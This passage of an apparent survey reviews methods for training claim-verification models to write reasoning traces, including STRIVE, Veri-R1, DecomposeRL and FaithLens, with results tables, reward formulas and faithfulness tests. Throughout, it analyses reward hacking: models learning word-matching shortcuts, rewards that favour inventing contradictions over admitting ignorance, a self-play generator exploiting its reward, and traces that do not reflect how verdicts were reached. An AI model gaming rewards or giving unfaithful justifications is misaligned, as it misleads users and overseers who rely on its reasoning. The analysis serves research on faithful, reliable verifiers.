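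The figure of under 1% for numbers also rests on the idealised assumption that a faulty trace can reach the right number only by luck. A model may write that 9 × 5 = 50 and still give 45 as its final answer. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, found arithmetic errors, inconsistencies or implausible values in about 34% of the solutions that reached the right answer to school mathematics problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six recurring patterns of this kind, including "miracle steps" that reach the right result by no intelligible route. In such cases the answer probably came from something other than the written steps.

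### STRIVE

Gong and colleagues adapted the loop to claim verification in 2025, with Llama-3-8B as the model and 600 training claims:

1. They wrote traces by hand for ten claims, using the layout with one block per sub-claim. Eight of the claims were refuted and two supported, because they wanted to teach the model to find errors. Fine-tuning on these examples produced a warm-up model.
2. The warm-up model wrote a trace for each of the 600 claims, and a fixed rule derived the verdict from the statuses of the sub-claims.
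3. Where the verdict was wrong, the model tried again with a hint.
4. A filter kept the traces that had the right verdict and a valid format.
5. They discarded the warm-up model and trained the original Llama on the kept traces and the ten handwritten ones.

They tested the result on HoVer claims that need two, three or four hops, and on the claims in FEVEROUS that rely on text alone. The figures are macro-F1:

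| Method | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | FEVEROUS (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for reasoning | 63.8 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 84.9 |
| Prompt with the structured examples | 69.7 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 85.7 |
| Training on labels alone | 64.2 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 91.5 |
| Unstructured self-training | 60.9 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 87.5 |
| STRIVE | 76.1 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 91.9 |

Unstructured self-training is Gong and colleagues' version of STaR, in which the model reasons in free form. On HoVer, it did worse than training on the labels alone, and at two and four hops it also did worse than a plain prompt with no training. This is consistent with faulty traces passing the filter, though Gong and colleagues did not count them.

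STRIVE did much better, but most of its lead comes from the ten handwritten examples. Gong and colleagues report that self-training improved on the warm-up model by 1.6% on two-hop claims and 4.4% on four-hop claims. Their other percentages are relative changes, so these are probably gains of about 1.2 and 2.9 points. If so, the warm-up model scored about 75 and 66 before self-training, compared with 63.8 and 57.5 for the plain reasoning prompt.

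The comparison with unstructured self-training is also uneven, because that model had neither the layout nor any handwritten traces. A fairer test would warm up a second model on the same ten traces rewritten as ordinary prose. Gong and colleagues tried the prose versions only as examples in a prompt. These gave slightly better results than the structured traces on two-hop claims but worse results on three- and four-hop claims.

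The reasoning traces hardly affect accuracy on simpler claims. On FEVEROUS, STRIVE beats label-only training by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of STRIVE's score. RoBERTa-NLI, an older entailment classifier that writes no reasoning, scored 74.6 on two-hop claims, only 1.5 points behind STRIVE, but trailed it by more than ten points on four-hop claims.

Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

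| Version | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRIVE | 76.1 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| No decomposition | 73.7 | 67.4 | 64.0 |
| No entity resolution | 76.0 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| No evidence citations | 75.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| No format check | 76.1 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| No hints | 75.9 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Two rounds | 76.0 | 70.6 | 68.4 |

Removing decomposition lowered performance the most, by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Identifying who or what a description refers to mattered mainly for claims with three or four hops, which tend to contain more such descriptions. Removing the citations lowered performance by about a point or less, and Gong and colleagues think citations are useful mainly because they make the trace easier to read.

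A second round of self-training made no difference. They think the layout activates an ability the model already has, so the model has nothing new to learn from further rounds. The second round also used the same 600 claims and the same filter, so any kind of faulty trace that passed the first time could pass again.

New training claims don't necessarily help either. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter verifier diagnose its own errors, then generated new claims aimed at its weakest error types. After four rounds, macro-F1 had risen by 14.9 points on HaluEval, a benchmark of errors by language models, but fallen by 12.4 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The average gain across the four benchmarks was about one point. They attribute the uneven results to the new claims all targeting weaknesses found on one kind of data.

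### Valid citations in faulty steps

STRIVE's format check requires each sub-claim to have its own block with a status, each step to use the prescribed keywords, and each citation to refer to something available at that step. A trace fails if it cites a fifth piece of evidence when there are only four, or cites sub-claim C2 while still checking C1. However, the check does not compare a step with the evidence it cites.

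The filter can miss faulty reasoning, as one of the finished model's traces shows. The claim is that Ben Karlin wrote a 2013 episode of a TV show called "Netflix", directed by the actor who played Kevin Arnold in *The Wonder Years*. The show was *Modern Family*, so "refuted" is correct, and the first block gives that reason. In the second block, the model identifies the actor as Fred Savage and accepts that he directed the episode, but marks this sub-claim as refuted because he did not play Kevin Arnold in 2013, which the claim doesn't require. The trace would still pass the filter because all its citations point to real evidence.

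In another trace, the model checks the claim that the builder of Shadow Creek Golf Course is a Jewish property developer who also owns the Encore hotel in Las Vegas. The model identifies the builder as Steve Wynn, finds nothing about his religion and marks that part as refuted. It then marks the ownership as supported, although the evidence it cites names Wynn Resorts, not Wynn, as the owner. The verdict matches the label, but the model has treated missing information as a contradiction and overlooked the distinction between Wynn and Wynn Resorts, which might have been the claim's real error.

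Filtering by verdict catches some omissions. When the model split a claim about two "zero-calorie" orange drinks, it dropped "zero-calorie" and wrongly answered "supported". The filter would reject that trace. If the drinks had been zero-calorie, the same omission would have led to the right verdict and the trace would have passed.

### Reasoning towards a known verdict

Without hints, the filter discards every claim the model gets wrong, and these are mostly hard claims. In *STaR*, hints raised the share of CommonsenseQA training questions with a usable trace from 69.7% to 86.7%, and final accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On school mathematics, they raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

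In STRIVE, the hint for a supported claim is that every detail is supported. For a refuted claim, the hint is "the claim should be refuted, locate the error in the reasoning chain". The prompt omits the model's earlier trace, so the model has to write a new one that ends in the given verdict. If the warm-up model did about as well on the training claims as on HoVer's test claims, between a quarter and a third of the 600 claims went through this step.

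The hint for refuted claims is easier to satisfy, because the model could refute the wrong sub-claim, such as the one about the badminton champion Lin Dan's nationality, and still pass.

A hinted trace cannot be a true account of how the verdict was reached, because the label fixed the verdict before the model wrote anything. The training example then omits the hint and presents the trace as the reasoning that led to the verdict. The trained model will not necessarily reason backwards, since it has to reach its own verdicts without hints, but it is still trained on justifications for verdicts it failed to reach by itself.

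*STaR* gives a clear example of an answer that did not follow from the reasoning trace. In some experiments, the training examples included hints, and the model learned that the final answer always matched the hint. When asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

Giving a model the right answer does not seem to improve its reasoning much. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to write reasoning traces with and without the right answer in the prompt, and scored the traces automatically. On 125 entailment problems from e-SNLI, none of the average scores changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was not limited to problems a model had failed, so it is indirect evidence about STRIVE's retries.

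Removing the hints from STRIVE lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points on two-hop and three-hop claims and by 1.3 points on four-hop claims. The 1.3-point drop is about one standard deviation of STRIVE's score, so even that may be due to chance. Gong and colleagues compared only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the traces became better or worse. Since removing the hints changes accuracy so little, leaving them out looks safer for anyone who wants to rely on the traces.

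### Checking each step before training

Zhang's filter shows what can be gained when a program can check the steps. It keeps a solution only if the answer is right, the arithmetic holds, the intermediate values agree with one another and the quantities are plausible. A four-billion-parameter model went through five rounds of self-training on school mathematics, with these accuracies in per cent:

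| Filter | Before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and valid steps | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

The stricter filter did slightly worse after one round, when it had a third less data, but did better later, so a one-round study would have missed the benefit. The filter is far from complete, since it tolerates errors in up to a fifth of the calculations it can read. It also passes solutions with no readable calculation by default, and these made up about 22% of the right-answer solutions in the first round.

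Calculation can't determine whether a sentence supports a reasoning step, so work on text in 2026 uses models as checkers, mostly outside claim verification. *DocTrace* (2026), on answering questions about long documents, keeps a training trace only if the selected pages contain enough information and earlier steps support each later one. *SAFE* (2026) filters questions, removing those for which it finds no path through the evidence to the answer. It then adds errors to sound reasoning paths to create training data for a model that checks individual steps. *Judging the Justification* (2026) keeps a wider range of traces but ranks those with the same correct verdict by the quality of their argument, so that preference training can favour the better one.

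*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) audits traces with a check that STRIVE lacks. A separate verifier estimates the probability that the evidence supports a step, first with the cited text visible and then with it blacked out. If the probability barely falls, the support did not come from the cited text. The same test could serve as a training filter, but it would require two extra model calls for every step.

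Such a filter depends on the accuracy of its checker, which is itself a verifier. In a small test, Wang and colleagues asked models whether each of 49 critiques was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 27%. When the models instead compared each critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, these figures rose to 92% and 73%, but training sets for claim verification rarely include human-written reasoning. Checking one step against one cited sentence should be easier than judging a whole critique, so a filter that checks a verifier's individual steps may do better than these figures suggest.

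Even a perfect checker would select traces for soundness, not faithfulness. Filtering by answer does not select for faithfulness either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers on mathematical and multi-hop tasks.

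## Reinforcement learning: rewarding the verdict and the steps

A self-training filter discards traces that end in the wrong verdict. Reinforcement learning uses them too, by making them less probable, and its reward can depend on more than the verdict. Rao and colleagues got poor results with the simplest reward, which covers only format and verdict. When they applied GRPO to their original one-billion-parameter model, its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell from 55.7% to 52.6%. A second run, which began after some supervised fine-tuning, reached 74.2%, below the 78.1% from supervised fine-tuning alone. When they read the outputs, they found that the model had become more likely to answer "yes" when the claim reused the passage's phrases, whether or not the passage supported it.

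### How GRPO compares outputs

GRPO expresses an output's standing in its group as a number, the advantage. If output *i* has reward rᵢ, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

To make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, training raises the group average of

min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and "clip" limits that ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good output's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, which keeps each update small. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

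Of the eight outputs for the Harrison claim, six have the right verdict and two have the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, σ is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a correct output's trace more strongly when correct verdicts are rarer, even if the model reached the verdict through a lucky mistake.

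When all eight outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the claim. This is one reason *DecomposeRL* filters out easy claims before training. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, also leaves the advantages unchanged. A format reward therefore has no effect once every output has the right format.

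### Why the plain reward may have failed

In Rao and colleagues' runs, the model wrote five outputs per claim, and a right verdict raised the reward by as much as a wrong one lowered it. Since about 79% of the claims were supported, they gave verdicts on unsupported claims 3.7 times as much weight. With these weights, a model that always answers "yes" gets an average verdict reward of zero, the same as a model that guesses. (The outputs in a group all concern one claim and share its weight, so dividing by σ would cancel the weighting once the format is right. Rao and colleagues used a variant, Dr. GRPO, which in its original form leaves out this division.)

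Matching words earns more reward than guessing. Suppose that 90% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones reuse the passage's phrases. A model that answers "yes" to exactly those claims has a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Real checking would earn more, but GRPO can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces sometimes. The original model scored 51.4% when asked to reason, so its correct verdicts were mostly luck, and there was little sound checking to reinforce.

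The second run's scores are hard to interpret because it started from a checkpoint, labelled "SFT-400", that may not have been fully fine-tuned. If the label means 400 training steps, supervised fine-tuning was only a third complete, because one pass through the data takes about 1,200 steps. Rao and colleagues don't report the checkpoint's score, so reinforcement learning may have improved on it and still ended below the fully fine-tuned model. They describe the result as a negative finding for one configuration, and suggest that longer training, a reward for evidence or a stronger tie to the fine-tuned model might change it.

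### Rewarding the right evidence

He and colleagues reward a model for the evidence it cites as well as for its verdict. Their model, Veri-R1, writes a plan, searches up to three times, reasons about what it finds, and ends with a label and a list of evidence items. Its reward is

R = 2Vw + E + F.

*V* is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. *E* compares the cited items with the "gold" items that annotators marked as evidence. It is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two, so omitting a gold item or citing an irrelevant one lowers *E*.

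The validity weight *w* is 1 if the model cites all the gold items, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. He et al. added this weight to stop the model from earning the label reward by a shortcut, such as answering "supported" after checking a single sub-claim.

Suppose the gold items for the Harrison claim are a sentence with his birth date and another with the album's release date. The model writes four outputs, all in the right format:

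| Output | Label part (2Vw) | Evidence (E) | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the verdict counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, both gold items | 2 | 1 | 4 | +1.65 | +0.58 |
| Right label, one gold item and one wrong one | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.64 | +0.58 |
| Wrong label, both gold items | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.07 | −1.73 |
| Right label, no evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.93 | +0.58 |

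A reward for the verdict alone would reinforce three of these outputs equally, whereas Veri-R1's reward reinforces only the first. The second output gets no reward for its correct label because it has only one of the two gold items, and the rule requires more than half. The output with the wrong label gets the second-highest reward, and training barely discourages it. In that output, the model found both dates but got the answer wrong, which is arguably closer to good checking than a correct guess. Still, the ranking is odd for a tool that people will use for its verdicts.

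When the correct label is "not enough information", the weight *w* is always 1, because such claims often have no clear gold evidence. A correct "not enough information" answer in the right format therefore earns at least 3 points, while a correct "supported" answer with half the evidence earns less than 2. This makes "not enough information" the safer answer when a search has gone badly, which may have affected the results. On EX-FEVER, a set of multi-hop claims, the share of "not enough information" claims that one model got fully right rose from 42% to 67%, compared with a rise from 6% to 17% for supported claims and from 5% to 11% for refuted ones. He et al. credit the training with making the model more cautious, but the exemption in the reward would produce the same pattern. The exemption can't explain all the gains, since on FEVER nearly all of the improvement came from supported and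 refuted claims.

He and colleagues tested every model with search, so they have no results for judging a passage that comes with the claim. They did train one version with the evidence supplied and another with search. These are averages over their five test sets, in per cent, for two models with three billion parameters each:

| Training | Qwen: right label | Qwen: right label and exact evidence | Llama: right label | Llama: right label and exact evidence |
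|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 24.5 | 47.2 | 17.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's traces | 53.7 | 24.4 | 49.0 | 18.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, evidence supplied | 59.5 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with search | 63.8 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 34.4 |

Training with evidence supplied raised label accuracy by 5.1 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Llama. These figures are closest to the task of checking a claim against a given passage, but they probably understate the benefit because the models had to search at test time, which this training didn't include. The much larger gains in the last row combine better judgement with better searching, and the experiment can't separate the two.

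The reward also influenced which skill improved most. The search-trained Qwen model beat GPT-4o on four of the five test sets when both the label and the evidence had to be exactly right, but lost on four of the five when only the label counted.

Training curves suggest that both evidence terms matter. Without the evidence reward, the match with gold evidence improved for about 40 steps and then got worse. Without the validity weight, the Qwen model cited all the gold items far less often after 60 steps. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a shortcut.

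These terms reward citations that an annotator would accept, and a reader can check those citations. But the terms don't measure whether the model relied on the cited items. In Veri-R1's output format, the label comes before the list of evidence, so the citations that earn the reward can't have influenced the label. The earlier reasoning could have influenced it, but the reward scores only the format of that reasoning.

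### Seven rewards for questions and answers

*DecomposeRL* goes further and scores the questions and answers in the trace. The reward is the sum of seven scores:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Format | Following the layout of questions, answers and verdict |
| Verdict | Matching the label |
| Question count | Asking about as many questions as GPT-5-mini did for the same claim |
| Diversity | Avoiding questions that resemble earlier ones |
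| Coverage | Giving answers from which a judge model can work out the label |
| Necessity | Giving answers that the judge needs to work out the label |
| Question quality | Asking answerable, single-focus questions and answering them correctly |

A program computes the first three scores. If GPT-5-mini wrote three questions, a trace with three questions gets 1 for question count, a trace with two or four gets 0.67, and a trace with six or more gets 0. The diversity score is a penalty based on embeddings. For each question after the first, the program measures its similarity to the most similar earlier question. It then adds up these similarities, divides by the number of questions, and makes the result negative. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, assigns the last three scores.

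For coverage, the judge is given the claim and the model's answers, but not the passage. If it still reaches the correct label, the trace scores 1. This penalises a trace whose answers leave out something important.

For necessity, the judge repeats this exercise with one answer removed at a time. The researchers had first asked it directly how relevant each question was, but it gave almost every question about 0.9, including tangential ones. The leave-one-out test gives each question one of four scores:

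| | Judge wrong without this answer | Judge right without this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right with all answers | +1 (necessary) | +½ (redundant) |
| Judge wrong with all answers | 0 (neutral) | −1 (harmful) |

The trace as a whole gets the lowest of its questions' scores, so one misleading answer can't hide among several good ones.

For the Harrison claim, suppose the model asks when Harrison was born and when the album came out. The judge needs both dates, so both questions score 1, and so does the trace. If the model also asks who recorded the album, the judge doesn't need that answer, so the third question scores ½ and lowers the trace's score to ½.

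Refuted claims seldom allow the full score, because the judge is instructed to answer "refuted" as soon as one answer contradicts any part of the claim. In the example about George Orwell's supposed Nobel Prize, the answer that he never won one is enough. The judge doesn't need the answers about who wrote the two novels, so the trace scores ½ at best. The model can't raise the score by asking only the decisive question, because it has to ask at least two. On most refuted claims, then, necessity can penalise a harmful answer but can't favour a concise trace over one with unnecessary questions.

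Question quality is the average over a trace's *n* questions of a product:

Q = (1/n) Σᵢ answerableᵢ × atomicᵢ × correctᵢ.

The first factor is 1 if the passage fully answers the question, and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of five checks that the question passes, such as asking about only one thing and naming something specific from the claim. The third is 1 if the answer agrees with the passage and adds nothing to it. If a question is answerable and passes four of the five checks but the answer is wrong, the product is 1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, whereas the average would be 0.6. Multiplying the factors therefore prevents a model from making up for wrong answers by writing well-formed questions, though it can still make up for one bad question with several good ones because the products are averaged across questions.

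### Where these rewards can mislead

The rule for "I don't know" answers doesn't work as intended. It leaves out the correctness factor, so the question scores answerable × atomic, to avoid penalizing an honest admission that the passage has no answer. But if the passage has no answer, the answerable factor is 0, so the score is still 0. A model that writes "I don't know" when the passage does contain the answer can get full marks for question quality.

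Merging "not enough information" into "refuted" adds to the problem. The passage doesn't address the claim about the iPhone X and Apple's record share price, so with only two labels the claim counts as "refuted". Suppose the model asks whether the passage credits the iPhone X and answers "I don't know". The judge can then choose "not enough information", which the paper's example implies doesn't count as "refuted", and the trace scores 0 for both coverage and necessity. If the model instead invents the answer "No, other products drove the record", the judge concludes "refuted", and the trace gains a point for coverage and at least half a point for necessity. It loses nothing on question quality, because the unanswerable question already scored 0.

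On claims like this, the model therefore earns more reward for inventing a contradiction than for admitting that it lacks the information. It is unknown whether the model learned to exploit this. The paper includes a trace in which the trained model admits that it doesn't know the vervet monkey's range, so training did not eliminate such answers.

None of the seven scores measures whether the answers are consistent with one another. According to one claim in CoverBench, three of the five highest-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American, but the table lists four Americans. The model answered that there were three, listed all five golfers correctly in its next answer, and then gave the verdict "supported" with a confidence of 0.998. The miscount may have led to the wrong verdict, or the "three" in the claim may have influenced both the count and the verdict.

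The necessity score can't settle such questions, because it removes an answer only from what the judge reads and leaves the model's own verdict unchanged. A question can be essential to the judge even if the model had reached its verdict before asking it. Coverage has the same limit, because it shows that the answers are sufficient for another model. Both scores reward a trace for being useful to its reader, which has some value for a fact-checker but is not evidence of faithfulness.

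### DecomposeRL's results

The main comparison covers nine datasets whose sources also supplied training claims, plus CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact. The figures are balanced accuracies in per cent. All the models have seven billion parameters, and each row below the full version leaves out one reward:

| Model | Nine in-domain datasets | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
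| Untrained, verdict only | 83.7 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
| Untrained, asked to reason | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck | 80.5 | 54.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| DecomposeRL, all rewards | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 69.8 |
| Without necessity | 86.2 | 53.9 | 76.1 | 65.0 |
| Without coverage | 86.2 | 57.1 | 74.6 | 65.9 |
| Without diversity | 85.7 | 58.2 | 74.9 | 66.6 |
| Without question quality | 85.6 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
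| Without question count | 86.2 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 68.1 |

*DecomposeRL* presents the last column as performance outside the training domain. That is doubtful for LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied training claims, including the paper's sample of the training data, a claim about Lil Jon's highest-ranked song. Even with this advantage, the trained model scored 77.0% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly below the untrained model's 77.2% with ordinary reasoning. CoverBench is the better test of new material, and training gained 2.8 points over ordinary reasoning there.

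In-domain accuracy hardly depends on any single reward. Out of domain, removing the necessity reward lowers accuracy the most, by 4.8 points on average, but nearly all of this comes from an 8.6-point drop on CoverBench. The drop on LLM-AggreFact is only 0.9 points, the smallest of any ablation on that benchmark.

Each row comes from a single training run, and CoverBench scores vary a lot between runs. In a separate experiment that changed the share of labelled claims, CoverBench accuracy was 62.5% with 100% labelled, 54.4% with 70%, 54.3% with 50%, 58.1% with 30% and 60.6% with 10%. The researchers attribute the dip in the middle to a conflict between the rewards for labelled and unlabelled claims. The dip could also be chance. If so, a difference of eight points between two runs would not be unusual, and the effect of the necessity reward might be much smaller than it looks.

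The experiments also didn't include a version trained on the same claims with only the format and verdict rewards, so it isn't clear how much the five other rewards contribute together. The paper reports that training collapses without the verdict reward, but the version with labels for only 10% of the claims used that reward just on those claims and still trained well.

The step rewards take a lot of compute. For a trace with three questions, the judge makes 13 assessments: one for coverage, three for necessity and nine for question quality. With eight traces per claim, that makes 104 assessments per claim. A full run took 240 GPU-hours. Replacing the judge with eight small classifiers cut this to 48, not counting a one-off 24 hours to train them. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points in-domain, 1.5 on CoverBench and 0.6 on LLM-AggreFact.

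### Training with a tenth of the labels

For unlabelled claims, *DecomposeRL* drops the verdict reward, since there is no label to compare the verdict with, and changes two others. The coverage reward goes to outputs that agree with the majority of the eight outputs for that claim. A question's necessity score becomes 1 if removing its answer changes the judge's verdict, and 0 otherwise.

With labels for 10% of the claims, the model averaged 84.6% in-domain, 60.6% on CoverBench and 78.7% on LLM-AggreFact. Its in-domain score was 0.9 points above the untrained model's 83.7% and 1.7 points below that of the model trained with all the labels, so a tenth of the labels produced about a third of the in-domain gain.

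The data filter had already used the labels of the other 90% of the claims to judge difficulty and balance the verdicts, so these claims also differed from typical unlabelled data. Someone with new, unlabelled claims couldn't filter them this way.

Both substitute rewards can reinforce mistakes. If five of eight outputs reach the wrong verdict, training makes that verdict more common. The simplified necessity score also rewards misleading answers. An answer that changes the judge's verdict from right to wrong scores 1, when it would have scored −1 if a label had been used.

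### Explanations that help a weaker model

Like its teacher, FaithLens writes a trace, then an explanation for the user, then a verdict. Si and colleagues measure how the explanation affects other models, and use the results first to select training examples and later as a reward.

The explanation filter for their fine-tuning data uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a label that is a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives it. With passage *p*, claim *c*, trace *t*, explanation *e* and correct label *y*, the condition for keeping an example is

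PPL(y | p, c, t, e) < PPL(y | p, c, t).

If the untrained student gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 after reading the trace, the perplexity is 1.11. If adding the explanation raises the probability to 0.95, the perplexity falls to 1.05 and the example stays. The filter removed 4,363 of the 21,296 examples that had passed the label check. It requires no minimum improvement, and many traces already state the verdict, so a tiny difference may often decide whether an example stays, and an explanation that merely repeats the verdict could pass.

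In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes seven outputs per claim. Each output can earn one point for the right verdict, one for the right format and one for its explanation. The explanation earns its point if an untrained eight-billion-parameter Llama model labels the claim correctly when given the passage, the claim and the explanation.

The reader might have been right without any explanation. GRPO partly corrects for this because it compares explanations of the same claim. If the reader always gets a claim right, all seven outputs earn the point, so it cancels out. The point makes a difference only when some explanations help and others don't, or when the reader's answers vary by chance.

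This is also why a weak reader works better than a strong one. When Si and colleagues used the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, GPT-4.1's average grade for the finished model's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a stronger reader can reach the right label despite a poor explanation, so the poor explanation still earns the point.

Leaving out parts of the training shows what each contributes:

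| Version | Macro-F1 on 12 datasets | Explanation grade |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| SFT, then rewards for verdict and format | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| SFT, then all three rewards | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| All three rewards, no SFT first | 83.4 | 88.1 |

The second row uses the same kind of reward as Rao and colleagues' failed runs, but here it raised macro-F1 by 3.1 points, so a plain reward can work. Si and colleagues trained a model eight times larger, and their reinforcement-learning stage used 16,714 new claims that take several steps to check, so word-matching would have earned less reward. The new claims may also account for part of the gain, since the SFT-only version was not trained on them.

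The explanation reward, which measures an explanation's value to a reader, added only 0.7 points of macro-F1 but raised the explanation grade by 5.7 points. Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 claims. They found FaithLens's more informative on 47% of the claims and less informative on 12%, but rated GPT-4o's slightly higher on readability.

On the data that Seo and colleagues had cleaned, FaithLens scored a macro-F1 of 86.4, slightly higher than GPT-5.2 (86.1) and its own teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 (84.4), and clearly higher than MiniCheck (80.7).

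The explanation reward doesn't depend on whether FaithLens's own verdict is right. An output with the wrong verdict earns 2 points if its explanation leads the reader to the right one, the same as an output with the right verdict and a useless explanation. In the first case, the explanation may contradict the verdict, and the reward has no separate penalty for that. The reader's response to an explanation is also little evidence of how FaithLens reached its verdict, because the reader is a different model. The trace comes first and has more opportunity to shape the verdict, but GPT-4.1 gave it a grade of only 75.5 as an explanation. Training had improved the text meant for users much more than the reasoning before it.

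### Harder claims instead of more rewards

In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the reward simple but change the claims by training two copies of one model against each other. A generator writes answers that a given document doesn't support, and a detector learns to tell them apart from supported ones. The detector's reward depends only on whether its verdict matches the label.

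The detector judges each of the generator's answers ten times. If it is right in a share *a* of these attempts, the generator earns 1 − *a*, so an answer that the detector gets right three times out of ten earns 0.7. The exception is an answer that the detector never gets right, which earns 0 because the detector couldn't learn from it.

The generator soon learned to exploit the reward by writing answers that the document did support. The detector usually left these unflagged, correctly, so they counted as successful deceptions. Yang and colleagues therefore require each generated answer either to omit the known correct answer or to name something that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalise refusals and empty replies. In a hand check of ten generated answers, 90% were unsupported with these rules, and none were unsupported without the requirement.

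On the cleaned LLM-AggreFact data, the detector's macro-F1 rose from 82.5 after SFT to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When Yang and colleagues left the generator untrained but gave the detector the same amount of reinforcement learning, macro-F1 rose to 83.3 after one round and fell to 73.6 after two.

GRPO's formula may explain that fall. Once the detector judges most of the generator's answers correctly every time, those answers have an advantage of zero. The remaining training signal comes from answers on which its verdicts still vary, and many of these probably have wrong labels. If so, repeating a plain reward on unchanged material increasingly trains the model on the errors in its data.

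The detector also outputs a list of unsupported phrases, and its verdict is "unsupported" whenever that list isn't empty. Yang and colleagues don't reward the choice of phrases, because their small generator can't reliably mark its own errors. If an answer gets a name wrong and the detector flags a correct date instead, the detector still receives the full reward.

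## Testing whether the reasoning produces the verdict

DecomposeRL's coverage and necessity rewards, like FaithLens's explanation reward, measure how a text affects another model. Tests of faithfulness instead change the reasoning trace, or the prompt that produced it, and check whether the verifier's own verdict changes.

### Support, recoverability and dependence

A trace can fail in three separate ways. The passage may not support every step. A reader who has the claim and the trace, but not the passage, may be unable to work out the verdict. Or the model's verdict may not depend on the trace. Each of these traces for the Harrison claim fails in only one way:

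| Trace and what the model does with it | Passage supports each step | Reader can recover the verdict | Verdict depends on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harrison was born in February 1942 and the album dates from November 1968, so he was 26." The model answers "refuted" because of this sum. | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The passage gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date." The model answers "supported", but would answer "refuted" without this sentence. | Yes | No | Yes |
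| "Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album dates from November 1968, so he was 25." The model would answer "supported" whatever it had written. | Yes | Yes | No |

The last trace is the most misleading for a reader, because nothing in it looks wrong.

Checking whether the evidence supports a reasoning step is itself a claim-verification task, with the step as the claim. *FaithRL* (2026) instructs its judge model to give a step a 1 only if it contains meaningful reasoning and the evidence fully supports it. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 traces, all from questions about supplied texts. Of the traces with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. Judge models had disagreed on the 437 traces, so the rate for ordinary traces may differ. Pham and colleagues call support from the supplied text "context faithfulness" and distinguish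 it from "process faithfulness", which concerns how the model actually decided.

A verdict may not be recoverable from the reasoning even when the individual steps look reasonable. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) checks separately whether the retrieved information supports the reasoning and whether the reasoning supports the answer. In one of its failing examples, the answer is "reality television", but the reasoning strays into parapsychology and real-time media and never justifies that answer.

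Whether the answer depends on a given step is much harder to judge by reading. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe a geometry problem in which a model twice writes that it may have made an error. The two sentences look equally important, but one left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Judge models asked to identify the influential steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

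### Four ways to intervene

Two of the most widely used tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One cuts the trace short. Applied to a verifier, it works like this:

1. The verifier writes a full trace and a verdict, and the tester splits the trace into sentences.
2. The tester keeps only the first *k* sentences, starting with none, and makes the verifier give its verdict at once.
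3. The tester repeats this for every *k* and records how often the verdict matches the original one.

When a verifier checking the Harrison claim has written only the birth date, it should not yet give any verdict a high probability. If it already gives "supported" a probability of 0.98, the rest of the trace did little to determine the verdict.

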